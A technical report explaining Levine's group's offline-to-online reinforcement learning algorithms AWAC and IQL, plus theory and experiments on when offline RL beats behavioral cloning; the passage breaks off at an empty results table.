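# Sergey Levine's offline-to-online reinforcement learning: AWAC, IQL and Cal-QL

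## Why stored data and practice are hard to combine, and AWAC (2020)

Offline-to-online reinforcement learning trains an agent, often a robot, in two stages. The agent first learns a behavior from stored records of earlier attempts at a task. It then acts, collects new records and improves on what it learned. Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his group published three algorithms for this: Advantage-Weighted Actor-Critic (AWAC) in 2020, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) in 2021 and Calibrated Q-Learning (Cal-QL) in 2023. The algorithms differ mainly in how they treat actions missing from the stored records.

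An ordinary reinforcement learning system learns from scratch by trial and error, and on a physical robot every trial takes time. Stored data can replace some of those trials but are seldom enough on their own. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cites a robotic grasping system that learned from about 500,000 logged attempts and still improved considerably with further practice. Most methods of the time did one of these well, learning from stored data or improving through practice, and the other badly. Ashvin Nair and Abhishek Gupta, who share first authorship of the AWAC paper, set out to explain why, with Levine as senior author.

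### Policies, values and critics

At each step, an agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a number, the reward r, and a new state s′. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

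The rest of this report uses three quantities. The value function V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s.

Actor-critic methods train two neural networks side by side. The critic estimates Q, and the actor is the policy. Training alternates between improving the critic's estimate for the current policy and shifting the policy toward actions that the critic rates highly. To train the critic, the algorithm takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s′) and moves Q(s,a) toward a target:

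$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,s')$$

This is the Bellman target, the reward received plus the critic's own estimate for the next step, where a′ is an action sampled from the current policy. Training one estimate on another is called bootstrapping.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps and gathers no new data. The behavior policy, π_β, is the rule or mixture of rules that produced the actions in that dataset. It may be a person with a joystick, an old controller, or several of each. The simplest way to use such data is behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning that copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. Cloning needs no critic, but it copies the bad actions along with the good ones. Online fine-tuning further trains an offline-trained agent on data that it collects by acting.

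### How one wrong value spreads

The critic learns only from state-action pairs in the dataset, but its target depends on the value of a′, which the current policy chooses. The policy may choose an out-of-distribution action, one that the dataset rarely or never pairs with the next state. With little or no data for that action, the network extrapolates, and its estimates will be too low for some actions and too high for others. The actor's training favors the actions with the highest estimates, so the policy shifts toward actions whose values the critic has overestimated.

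Suppose an unseen action has a true value of 3 and the critic estimates it at 10. With γ = 0.99, the target for the action that led there is too high by 6.93. The critic then learns a wrong value for that earlier action, even though the data contains good evidence about it, and the wrong value enters the targets one step further back. If the policy keeps choosing the actions along this path, about 60 percent of the original error remains fifty steps earlier.

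Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, named this bootstrapping error and gave a bound on its growth. Let ζ_k be the total error of the Q-function after k rounds of training, and δ_k the error made in fitting the targets of round k. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

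Each round adds a new fitting error to the discounted error from the round before. The maximum is taken over all actions, including unseen ones, for which training never directly reduces δ. Kumar and colleagues showed the effect with soft actor-critic (SAC) on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. SAC trained on a fixed set of expert data and ended with negative returns, while its critic predicted very large positive ones. Adding more data of the same kind did not fix the problem, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting.

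Overrating an action does much less harm online. As Levine and colleagues explain, the agent will try the action, receive a lower reward than it predicted, and add that experience to its training data. An agent trained offline never gets this correction. A short period of practice afterward can supply it, but may not repair the errors from offline training, because the agent may start practice with a very poor policy. If the task gives reward only for complete success, an agent following such a policy may never receive any.

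### The diagnosis on HalfCheetah

In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested how well existing methods could learn from stored data and then continue learning online. They again used HalfCheetah, with a dataset of 15 demonstrations from an expert policy and 100 weaker trajectories from a behavioral clone of the expert.

Some methods fine-tune only on fresh experience from the current policy, and others judge actions by the total reward recorded after them. Both kinds learned steadily, but about ten times more slowly than off-policy actor-critic methods, which reuse old data through a bootstrapped critic. One of the slow methods was AWR, which Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. In a blog post with the same title as the *AWAC* paper, Nair and Gupta (2020) attributed the difference to "stitching". If one recorded trajectory reaches the middle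 of a route and another leads from the middle to the goal, a bootstrapped critic can join the two halves, because it uses the value of the second half to estimate the value of the first.

SAC has such a critic, but its learning curve with the stored data looked much like its curve without them. Cloning the demonstrations to give SAC a good initial policy did not help either. Performance dropped when online training began and then followed roughly the same course as training from scratch. Bootstrapping error explains this, since a good actor paired with an inaccurate critic soon learns the critic's mistakes. The finding holds only for plain SAC. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, made SAC work without offline pretraining by normalizing the critic's layers, drawing half of each batch from the stored data and using a large ensemble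 of critics.

The third case was BEAR, which Kumar and colleagues had proposed to remedy bootstrapping error. BEAR restricts the policy to actions that the behavior policy takes with more than some small probability, but lets it choose freely among them. It performed far better than SAC after offline training, then hardly improved online. When Nair and colleagues loosened the constraint, BEAR showed the same early drop in performance as SAC.

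Their explanation concerns the model of the behavior policy, π_β. The algorithm isn't given π_β, so methods of this family train a second network to imitate it. Offline, this network has to be fit only once. During fine-tuning, the data become a changing mixture of demonstrations, cloned attempts and the agent's own new attempts, and the model fit this mixture less well as new data came in. A constraint that depends on an inaccurate model can keep the policy from taking good actions. The evidence is only suggestive, since it consists of two curves that move together on one task, and the paper presents the link as a possible explanation. It still motivated AWAC's design, which keeps the constraint but drops the model.

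### Deriving AWAC

AWAC starts from the same kind of constrained problem as the earlier methods. In every state, find the policy with the highest expected advantage that stays close to the behavior policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the right is the average, over actions drawn from π, of log π(a|s) − log π_β(a|s). It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if π gives any probability to an action that π_β never takes.

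The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price λ to the constraint and maximize the advantage minus λ times the divergence. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives log π(a|s) = log π_β(a|s) + A(s,a)/λ plus a constant that is the same for every action in the state. Taking exponentials yields the closed form

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_\beta(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

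where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under the constraint is the behavior policy with every action scaled up or down according to its advantage. A small λ sharpens the preference for good actions, and a very large λ brings back the behavior policy.

The formula still contains the unknown π_β. AWAC gets rid of it in the next step, which fits the actor network π_θ to π*. The fit minimizes the divergence of π* from π_θ, taken in the direction that averages over actions from π*. Since π* is just π_β with weights, an average over π* equals a weighted average over π_β, and samples from π_β are already at hand: they are the recorded actions. The actor update becomes

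$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

This is weighted maximum likelihood, or advantage-weighted cloning. It is behavioral cloning with each recorded action weighted in proportion to the exponential of its scaled advantage. If the critic rates all actions alike, the update reduces to plain cloning. Using the opposite direction of the divergence would have required computing the probability π_β(a|s), and therefore the behavior model that caused trouble for BEAR.

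The exact update would divide each weight by Z(s), but AWAC omits this step. When Nair and colleagues tried dividing by an estimate of Z(s) from ten sampled actions per state, success fell to zero on two of their three simulated hand tasks. They argue that the omission is probably harmless because Z(s) changes only how much each state counts, not how actions rank within a state.

AWR had already used this weighting, with the same closed form and the same regression. It computes advantages from the returns that followed the recorded actions under the policies that collected the data. AWAC instead uses a bootstrapped critic of the current policy, and so regains the ability to stitch trajectories together.

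The complete training loop is short:

1. Put the stored dataset into a buffer, and initialize the actor and the critic.
2. Draw a batch of recorded steps from the buffer.
3. For each step, sample a next action a′ from the current policy, compute the Bellman target, and move the critic toward it.
4. Compute the advantages of the recorded actions and update the actor by advantage-weighted cloning.
5. After a set number of offline rounds, also run the policy in the environment and add the new trajectories to the buffer. Return to step 2.

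AWAC uses the same updates offline and online. Its constraint keeps the actor close to the behavior policy, which shifts toward the agent's recent behavior as the buffer fills with the agent's own attempts.

### Three actions, and a fourth that nobody tried

For example, a dataset might contain three equally common actions in one state, with Q-values of 1, 2 and 4. V(s) is the same for all three, so it cancels out. With λ = 1, the exponentials of the Q-values are about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, which sum to 64.7, so the actions' probabilities are about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. With λ = 0.3, which Nair and colleagues used for manipulation tasks, the best action's probability would be more than 0.99.

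The critic might also wrongly assign a value of 10 to a fourth action that appears nowhere in the data. An actor that maximized the Q-value would choose this action every time. AWAC's actor update gives it no weight, however high its estimate climbs, because π_β = 0 for this action and so no batch contains it.

The critic has less protection from unseen actions. Step 3 of the loop samples a′ from the actor network, which outputs a smooth distribution over continuous actions and so gives some probability to actions around and between the recorded ones. If the policy gives the fourth action a 5 percent chance, the average next-step value in the target rises from about 3.65 to about 3.96, and the overestimate spreads to earlier states as before. AWAC keeps the actor near the data, which limits how often the critic evaluates unseen actions but does not prevent it. AWR avoids this bootstrapping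 error by relying on recorded returns, but it learns more slowly than AWAC.

The example also shows a drawback of the KL constraint. If the best action made up 1 percent of the data and the other two shared the rest, AWAC's formula with λ = 1 would give it a probability of only about 0.10. Levine and colleagues had described the extreme case in their tutorial. When the behavior policy is uniformly random, the data cover every action and learning should be easy, but a KL limit still forces the learned policy to remain partly random. BEAR's type of constraint avoids this in principle because it restricts which actions the policy may take, not how often it takes them. AWAC trades this theoretical advantage for an update that needs no behavior model.

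### Simulated hands and real robots

The main simulated tests used a five-fingered hand on three tasks: turning a pen to a given orientation, unlatching and opening a door, and carrying a ball to a target. The reward distinguished only success from failure. For each task the stored data comprised 25 human demonstrations and 500 trajectories from a policy cloned from them. AWAC solved the pen task after 120,000 steps of online practice, the equivalent of about 20 minutes. The other off-policy and offline methods made some progress on the pen and mostly failed on the door and the ball. The success rates show how much of the result came from practice:

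| Task | Cloning all stored data | AWAC after online fine-tuning | Online steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 76% | 98% | 800,000 |
| Door | 0% | 95% | 800,000 |
| Ball | 1% | 54% | 4,000,000 |

Copying the data almost never worked on the door and ball tasks, so AWAC cannot have succeeded there by copying alone. On the ball task, AWAC practiced for four million steps, or about eleven hours at the pen task's rate, and its policy still failed nearly half the time.

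AWAC could also use poor data. In a simulated pushing task with 500 trajectories of random motion, it learned faster online than the alternatives. Its advantage was smaller on three standard locomotion tasks with expert demonstrations. One rival method matched it on HalfCheetah and another on a four-legged runner, but none matched it on all three tasks. CQL, an offline method from the same year that lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, matched AWAC offline but did not improve with practice.

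Nair and colleagues also ran AWAC on D4RL, a public collection of datasets of graded quality, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. With random data for a one-legged hopper, 500,000 steps of practice raised the score from 9.6 to 62.8. On HalfCheetah, AWAC finished lower when it started from better data. Its score rose from 2.2 to 52.9 with random data, but only from 37.4 to 41.1 with medium-quality data. One possible explanation is that mediocre but consistent data keep the policy from changing more than random data do, though the pattern did not appear on the other two robots in the set.

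Three experiments used real robots. A three-fingered claw had to rotate a valve by 180 degrees, using 10 demonstrations and 200 trajectories from an imitation-trained policy. A Sawyer robot arm had to hook a drawer handle and slide the drawer open, using 10 demonstrations and 500 further trajectories. A four-fingered hand on a Sawyer arm had to move an object to the center of a table, using 19 demonstrations and 50 further trajectories. The claw and drawer tasks gave a reward only for success, while the hand task gave a graded reward based on distances. Automatic resets let the robots practice without supervision.

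In all three cases, AWAC performed about as well as the best competing method after offline training and then improved steadily, while the others improved slowly or not at all. The competing methods were only behavioral cloning and two versions of SAC, because there was not enough hardware time for a full comparison. The robot experiments therefore show that AWAC works outside simulation, but the evidence for its advantage over BEAR and other offline methods comes from the simulated tasks.

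### Limits

Nair and colleagues name three limits of their work. First, the strength of the constraint is hard to choose. They set λ by hand, at 0.3 for manipulation and 1.0 for locomotion, and tuning it automatically would require access to π_β, which AWAC was designed to do without. Second, they had no theory of what makes an algorithm good at fine-tuning. Third, they tested each robot and task separately, without pooling data across them. They did not test maze navigation, where AWAC later performed poorly in the IQL paper's comparisons.

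Nair and Gupta add a problem that advantage weighting does not solve, because AWAC corrects for a mismatch in actions but not in states. If the data contain one solution to a task and the robot discovers a better one during practice, most of the buffer still consists of states from the old solution. Both networks therefore train mostly on states that the improved policy will never visit.

Another objection is that the weights make little use of much of the data. In the three-action example, two thirds of the data receive about 16 percent of the influence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence that Levine co-wrote, criticize weighted regression for discarding or playing down data in this way. They trained a large robot model on all of its data, with an extra input that marks each action as having a high or a low advantage. When they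 trained a version with AWR on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts, it reached a reasonable success rate but folded more slowly. They learned their value function from recorded returns, without bootstrapping, so the result is evidence against the exponential weighting that AWAC shares with AWR but doesn't test AWAC's bootstrapped critic.

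## IQL (2021): learning without evaluating unseen actions

AWAC never copies an unseen action, but its critic still evaluates whatever action the current policy would take next. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) removes that evaluation. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) trains the value function with an asymmetric squared error, which lets it find the best action that the data support in each state while computing Q-values only for actions in the data.

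### From the average action to the best one

SARSA, an older method named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, trains only on actions in the data. It uses the same Bellman target as AWAC, except that a′ is the next action in the recorded trajectory instead of a sample from the learned policy. This avoids bootstrapping error from unseen actions. But training with squared error makes Q(s,a) an average over the behavior policy's next actions, including bad ones, so the learned values describe that policy.

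IQL needs something close to the maximum over the recorded actions, and gets it from the expectile loss:

$$L_2^{\tau}(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$$

Here u is the target minus the estimate, and the indicator 𝟙(u<0) is 1 when the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. The τ-expectile is the estimate that minimizes the expected loss. At τ = 0.5, the loss weights overestimates and underestimates equally, and the expectile is the mean. At τ = 0.9, an estimate that is too low adds nine times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so the expectile moves up toward the largest targets.

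The three equally common actions in the AWAC example have Q-values of 1, 2 and 4. At τ = 0.9, their expectile m solves 0.9(4 − m) = 0.1[(m − 1) + (m − 2)], which gives 3.55. The expectile is 2.33 at τ = 0.5, 2.85 at 0.7 and 3.95 at 0.99. The fourth action, which the critic wrongly valued at 10, doesn't affect the expectile at any τ because no recorded step contains it.

### Good choices and lucky outcomes

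The simplest design would apply this loss directly to SARSA's targets. Those targets vary because the behavior policy chose different actions and because the same action can lead to different outcomes, so an upper expectile of them is optimistic about both the choice of action and its outcome.

Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 one time in ten and otherwise to a state worth 0, while another action always leads to a state worth 2. Leaving rewards and discounting aside, the gamble is worth 1 on average. Its expectile at τ = 0.9 is 5, so the direct method would prefer it to the reliable action. Kostrikov and colleagues call the good outcome a "lucky" sample, and they avoid the problem by training a separate value function:

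$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\left[L_2^{\tau}\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\right]$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim \text{data}}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

The loss for V takes an upper expectile over actions. The loss for Q is an ordinary squared error, which averages over the environment's responses, so the gamble gets its correct value of 1. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) revives the direct version in its method, ENQ, which applies an upper expectile to Q-targets that span several steps.

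IQL extracts its policy with the same advantage-weighted cloning as AWAC, using Q(s,a) − V(s) as the advantage. Because the losses for Q and V don't contain the policy, this extraction can run alongside value learning or after it. During online fine-tuning it runs alongside, since the agent needs an up-to-date policy to collect data.

In continuous tasks the same state rarely occurs twice, so the data seldom contain several actions to compare in one state. The V network must instead estimate how well the best actions taken in similar states turned out. IQL avoids extrapolating to unseen actions, but it still depends on generalizing between states.

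### The limit theorem, and why τ stays below 1

Kostrikov and colleagues proved that IQL recovers the best values the data can support:

$$\lim_{\tau\to 1} V_\tau(s) = \max_{a:\ \pi_\beta(a|s)>0} Q^*(s,a)$$

Q* is the optimal Q-function for an agent restricted to actions that the behavior policy sometimes takes. The proof shows that, as τ rises, V_τ never decreases, it never exceeds the maximum on the right, and the expectile of a bounded variable approaches its largest possible value. The theorem applies when both losses are minimized exactly, so it assumes data without sampling error and networks that can represent any function.

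At any τ below 1, the result also depends on how common the good actions are. If the action worth 4 made up only 1 percent of the data and the other two shared the rest equally, the expectile would be 1.94 at τ = 0.9 and 2.75 at τ = 0.99. Rare good actions therefore require a τ very close to 1, which makes optimization harder. At τ = 0.99, errors in one direction count 99 times as much as errors in the other, so a few high targets dominate training. If some of those Q-values are overestimates, they push V up too.

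Kostrikov and colleagues tuned τ, using 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for simulated locomotion. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), Kang, Ma and colleagues found that a high τ cut IQL's locomotion score by 16.2 percent.

### Mazes and stitching

Kostrikov and colleagues used a small U-shaped maze to show the difference between valuing the behavior policy and approximating the best policy. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and a quarter of its moves sent it to a random state. The dataset held 1 optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random actions. The researchers compared IQL at τ = 0.95 with Onestep RL, which estimates the behavior policy's values and improves on them once. Onestep RL's values faded too quickly with distance from the goal and produced a poor policy, while IQL's values closely matched the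 optimal ones.

A simple example shows how the value fades. Suppose that at a junction one recorded trajectory in ten takes the path to the goal, worth 1, and the others earn nothing. SARSA's value for the junction is 0.1, while IQL's with τ = 0.9 is 0.5. With three such junctions in a row, SARSA's value at the start is 0.001, which estimation noise can easily hide, while IQL's is 0.125. This matters for stitching because a route joined from several trajectories may pass through many such junctions.

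The AntMaze tasks in the D4RL collection test stitching with a simulated four-legged robot. The medium and large mazes come with few or no near-optimal trajectories. D4RL's locomotion datasets, by contrast, include many good runs that an agent can simply copy. The totals below cover six AntMaze tasks and nine locomotion tasks:

| Method | AntMaze | Locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 100.2 | 466.7 |
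| AWAC | 107.7 | 450.7 |
| Onestep RL | 125.3 | 684.6 |
| CQL | 303.6 | 698.5 |
| IQL | 378.0 | 692.4 |

IQL, CQL and Onestep RL scored nearly the same on locomotion tasks. On the two large mazes, Onestep RL scored 0 on both, CQL scored about 15 on each, and IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. IQL also trained faster, taking 20 minutes for a million updates, compared with 80 for a fast reimplementation of CQL.

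These were leading results in 2021, but the locomotion ranking depended on tuning. Kang and colleagues raised CQL's locomotion total to 731.9 by changing its learning rate, its activation function and the number of actions it sampled. They found no better settings for IQL than the official ones, and several individual changes each lowered its score by more than 100 points. One of these changes was training the policy after the value networks instead of alongside them, which should make no difference in theory. In *Flow Q-Learning*, Park, Li and Levine (2025) described the standard D4RL tasks as saturated.

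Kostrikov and colleagues also fine-tuned agents online for a million steps on the six mazes and the three hand tasks from the AWAC paper. IQL's total score rose from 408.2 to 597.7, and AWAC's from 154.4 to 211.4. AWAC's maze total barely changed, from 107.7 to 108.3, probably because its offline policy almost never reached the goal in the larger mazes. AWAC remained better than IQL at turning the pen, finishing at 70.3 against 60.7. CQL reached 99.4 on both of the smallest mazes, above IQL, but ended at 0 on three of the four larger ones. IQL was thus the most dependable starting point for fine-tuning of the three, though Cal-QL later improved faster online.

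### What the policy loses

A good critic helps only if policy extraction uses it. Park, Frans and colleagues, including Levine, tested this step separately in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024). They trained critics with IQL and other methods that need no policy, then extracted policies from the same critics in different ways. They independently varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy, across eight environments and 15,488 runs.

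The main alternative to advantage-weighted cloning was a policy-gradient step with a cloning term:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{data}}\left[Q\big(s,\mu_\pi(s)\big) + \alpha \log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

Here μ_π(s) is the policy's mean action. The Q-term moves this action in the direction that raises its estimated value, while the cloning term, with strength α, pulls the policy toward the recorded action. This method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings, all except a robot manipulation task with camera images. On data from exploratory policies for a simulated walker, the same IQL critic scored 99 with weighted cloning and 191 with the gradient step. With weighted cloning, performance always depended on the amount of policy data, a sign that the policy was not making full use of the critic.

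Park and colleagues offer three explanations. First, weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions, whereas a gradient can move the policy somewhat beyond them. Second, the exponential weights in weighted cloning let a few examples dominate, so a policy trained on little data overfits. Third, every weight is positive, so each update raises the probability of recorded actions, both good and bad. If each state appears only once in the data, a flexible network can memorize all the recorded actions and end up close to plain cloning.

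The gradient step needs Q-values for actions that the policy proposes, including unseen ones, so it gives up part of the protection that motivated IQL. Overestimates do less damage than in an ordinary actor-critic method, because V and Q still train only on recorded actions. An overestimate for an unseen action can mislead the policy, but it cannot enter the Bellman targets and spread to earlier states.

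The study also found a second bottleneck, the policy's performance in unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues fine-tuned IQL agents on six D4RL tasks and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, online practice reduced this distance only in the states the agent visited during that practice, not in states drawn from the dataset. The measure is imperfect, since an action can differ from the expert's and still be good, but the results suggest that the offline policies already acted about as well as they could in familiar states and failed mostly in unfamiliar ones. Data from experts with added random noise often worked better than cleaner data, because the noise took the robot to more states.

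### Critics that choose among proposals

Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, traced a further weakness in IQL's policy to a mismatch with its critic. They showed that an expectile is the ordinary average under a reweighted behavior policy, in which actions with Q-values above V get weight τ and actions below it get 1 − τ. In the three-action example at τ = 0.9, this implicit policy takes the best action nine times out of eleven and each of the others once, for an average of 3.55. Advantage-weighted cloning fits a different policy, which IQL represents as a Gaussian with a single peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, that peak may fall in the middle, where the obstacle is.

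IDQL keeps IQL's critic but trains a diffusion model to imitate the actions in the dataset, weighting them all equally. The model generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and it can represent several distinct good actions. At each step, the agent samples candidate actions from the model and takes the one with the highest Q-value. This raised the AntMaze total from 378.0 to 474.6. Because the critic now evaluates generated actions while the agent is running, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues had to redesign the diffusion network to produce fewer outliers that might receive falsely high values.

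Implicit flow Q-learning (IFQL) replaces the diffusion model with a flow model, which carries random noise to an action along a learned path. Park and colleagues introduced it as a comparison for their own method, flow Q-learning (FQL), on 50 harder tasks from OGBench, a newer collection. Success rates averaged about 23 percent for IQL, 30 for IFQL and 44 for FQL. FQL trains an ordinary actor-critic pair instead of using IQL's critic, and its actor follows the critic's gradient while staying close to a cloned flow model. A flow version of AWAC, built on the same code and differing from FQL only in policy extraction, averaged about 16 percent. That comparison supports the 2024 criticism of weighted cloning, this time using a much richer type of policy.

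### Cloning after the old data are gone

Because proposing actions is separate from choosing among them, a designer can also update one part and freeze the other. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues had tried this in fine-tuning with the old data still available. On the mazes, agents with a frozen diffusion model finished with a score of 559.1, compared with 548.2 for agents that updated everything.

Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* (October 2026) that the difference becomes much larger when the agent loses access to the old data. They pretrained IFQL, FQL and a method that plans short sequences of actions, then discarded the offline dataset and fine-tuned for a million steps on 35 OGBench tasks. Continued cloning erased the pretrained behavior because the model now learned to imitate only the agent's own recent actions. The model's error on held-out offline actions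 rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps. The agent's actions became less varied, and the critic, trained on repetitive data, became worse at distinguishing good states from bad ones.

Freezing the cloned model while the critic kept learning prevented this collapse. On a two-cube manipulation task, final success was 85 percent with immediate freezing and 40 percent with continued cloning. On a robot soccer task, the figures were 71 and 19 percent. Making the cloning loss ten times stronger or weaker did not help.

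Islam and colleagues also tested which part of IFQL mattered. The agent still improved when they replaced the expectile loss with a standard Bellman loss, but it stopped learning entirely when they replaced the flow model with a Gaussian policy. In this setting, the richer policy therefore contributed more than IQL's critic. However, a frozen model may not propose suitable actions if the environment changes substantially.

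### Large robot models

Amin and colleagues extract the policy differently in the π∗0.6 report, first released in November 2025. Their robot model's input includes a short text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and at run time the model receives the positive one. The team labeled all human corrections as positive. On varied laundry and espresso making, adding data from the robots' own attempts and these corrections more than doubled successful completions per hour. For each new round, they restarted training from the original pretrained model, which they found helped avoid drift. The method addresses policy extraction, as IQL does, but does not use IQL's critic.

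IQL's way of learning values has also been used to train large robot models. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a single model across a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. Their value network predicts a distribution of Q-values for the recorded actions, and they use a quantile of it in place of IQL's expectile. They train the policy, a flow model, on targets derived from the critic's gradient, which is the kind of extraction that the 2024 study favored. The model reached an average success rate of 95 percent on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea, and typically needed only a few hours of practice on the robots.

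## When offline RL beats copying the demonstrator (2022)

AWAC and IQL both extract their policies by weighted behavioral cloning. Plain cloning is simpler, and by 2021 researchers disagreed about when offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) was worth the added complexity. Offline RL clearly did better on D4RL's mazes, where it helps to combine parts of different trajectories (stitching). Results from several other studies, including work on human demonstrations of robot tasks, favored cloning, or cloning only the best trajectories. Published results on the simulated hand tasks conflicted.

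In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions under which offline RL does better than cloning. They tested a hard case, asking whether it could do so even when cloning gets expert data. Aviral Kumar had earlier led the work on BEAR and CQL, and Levine was again the senior author. ICLR 2022 lists the paper as *Should I Run Offline Reinforcement Learning or Behavioral Cloning?*

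### Two bounds on the loss

The theory covers tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and a dataset of N recorded steps. A policy's loss is the best achievable expected return minus the policy's expected return. The effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards count, so γ = 0.99 gives H = 100. Under the bounded-return condition, the discounted rewards of any trajectory add up to at most 1, as in a task that gives a single reward, for success.

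The coverage coefficient C* compares the data with what the optimal policy does:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here d* is the share of time the optimal policy spends on a state-action pair, and μ is that pair's share of the data. C* equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy and is large when the data mostly consist of state-action pairs that policy never visits.

The cloning algorithm in the analysis copies the recorded action frequencies and acts at random in states without records. The RL algorithm estimates the environment by counting, subtracts a penalty from each reward that is larger where records are few, and then plans. It stands in for conservative methods such as CQL. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

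$$\text{loss}_{\text{cloning}} \lesssim \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{loss}_{\text{RL}} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

The first cloning term is the performance lost by copying an imperfect demonstrator, and more data do not reduce it. Both RL terms shrink toward zero as data accumulate, though the square-root term shrinks slowly.

With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million recorded steps of perfect data, the cloning bound is 0.01 and the RL bound is 0.11. If one recorded step in a hundred comes from some other policy, C* rises to about 1.01. The RL bound barely changes, but the cloning bound rises to about 0.5 because in the worst case a single wrong action loses the whole return.

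### Perfect experts and critical states

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with perfect expert data and no further assumptions, every offline method has a worst-case loss of at least about |S|H/N. Cloning already achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors. The loss comes entirely from states missing from the dataset, where the recorded rewards don't help and both cloning and offline RL can only guess.

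C* can exceed 1 even when the expert never makes a mistake, for instance if a robot starts from different positions after training than it did in the demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues argue that offline RL can then benefit from the structure of the task. They call a state non-critical if a large set of actions is nearly as good as the best one and the rest are clearly worse. For example, a robot arm far from an object can approach it in many ways, but has to be precise when grasping it. There is also more room for error in a wide tunnel than in a narrow doorway, and every state along a cliff edge is critical.

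In non-critical states, offline RL can use rewards to quickly separate good-enough actions from bad ones, whereas cloning reproduces whatever mixture it saw. Formally, offline RL does at least as well as cloning, up to constants, if no policy spends more than 1/H of its time in critical states (about one step per horizon) and the data includes a minimum number of records for every action in every state. A consistent expert would not try every action, so the result is better read as support for the intuition than as a guarantee about demonstrations.

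### Noisy data and long horizons

The second case for offline RL drops the expert data. Suppose that the demonstrator sometimes strays, and that every state-action pair on which the optimal policy spends at least b/H of its time makes up at least a share b of the dataset. The RL bound becomes

$$\text{loss}_{\text{RL}} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*|S|}{N}$$

With b fixed and plenty of data, the horizon-dependent part of the offline RL bound grows as √H, while the bound for cloning the same number of expert steps grows as H. Making the task four times longer therefore doubles that part of the offline RL bound and quadruples the cloning bound.

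This compares how fast the error bounds grow, not how large they are. In the example above, with b = 0.005, the RL bound rises from about 0.23 at a horizon of 100 to 0.43 at 400, while the cloning bound rises from 0.01 to 0.04 and remains far smaller. Kumar and colleagues get their √H rate by setting b near √H/N, but then the second term alone is about √H, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1. The bounds suggest why noisy data might help on long tasks, but the evidence that such data does help comes from the experiments.

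### What happened in the experiments

Kumar and colleagues began with small grid worlds containing lava, where each move had a 10 percent chance of going astray. Cloning did best on perfect data, but offline RL did much better when the starting positions changed or random data was added.

The larger tests used CQL. In three tasks a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, sometimes after clearing an obstruction. The expert data were 5,000 successful trajectories from a script, and the noisy data were 5,000 trajectories from a less reliable version of it, failures included. The other tasks were AntMaze navigation, with scripted experts, and simulated hand manipulation, with human ones. Success rates, in percent, were as follows:

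| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
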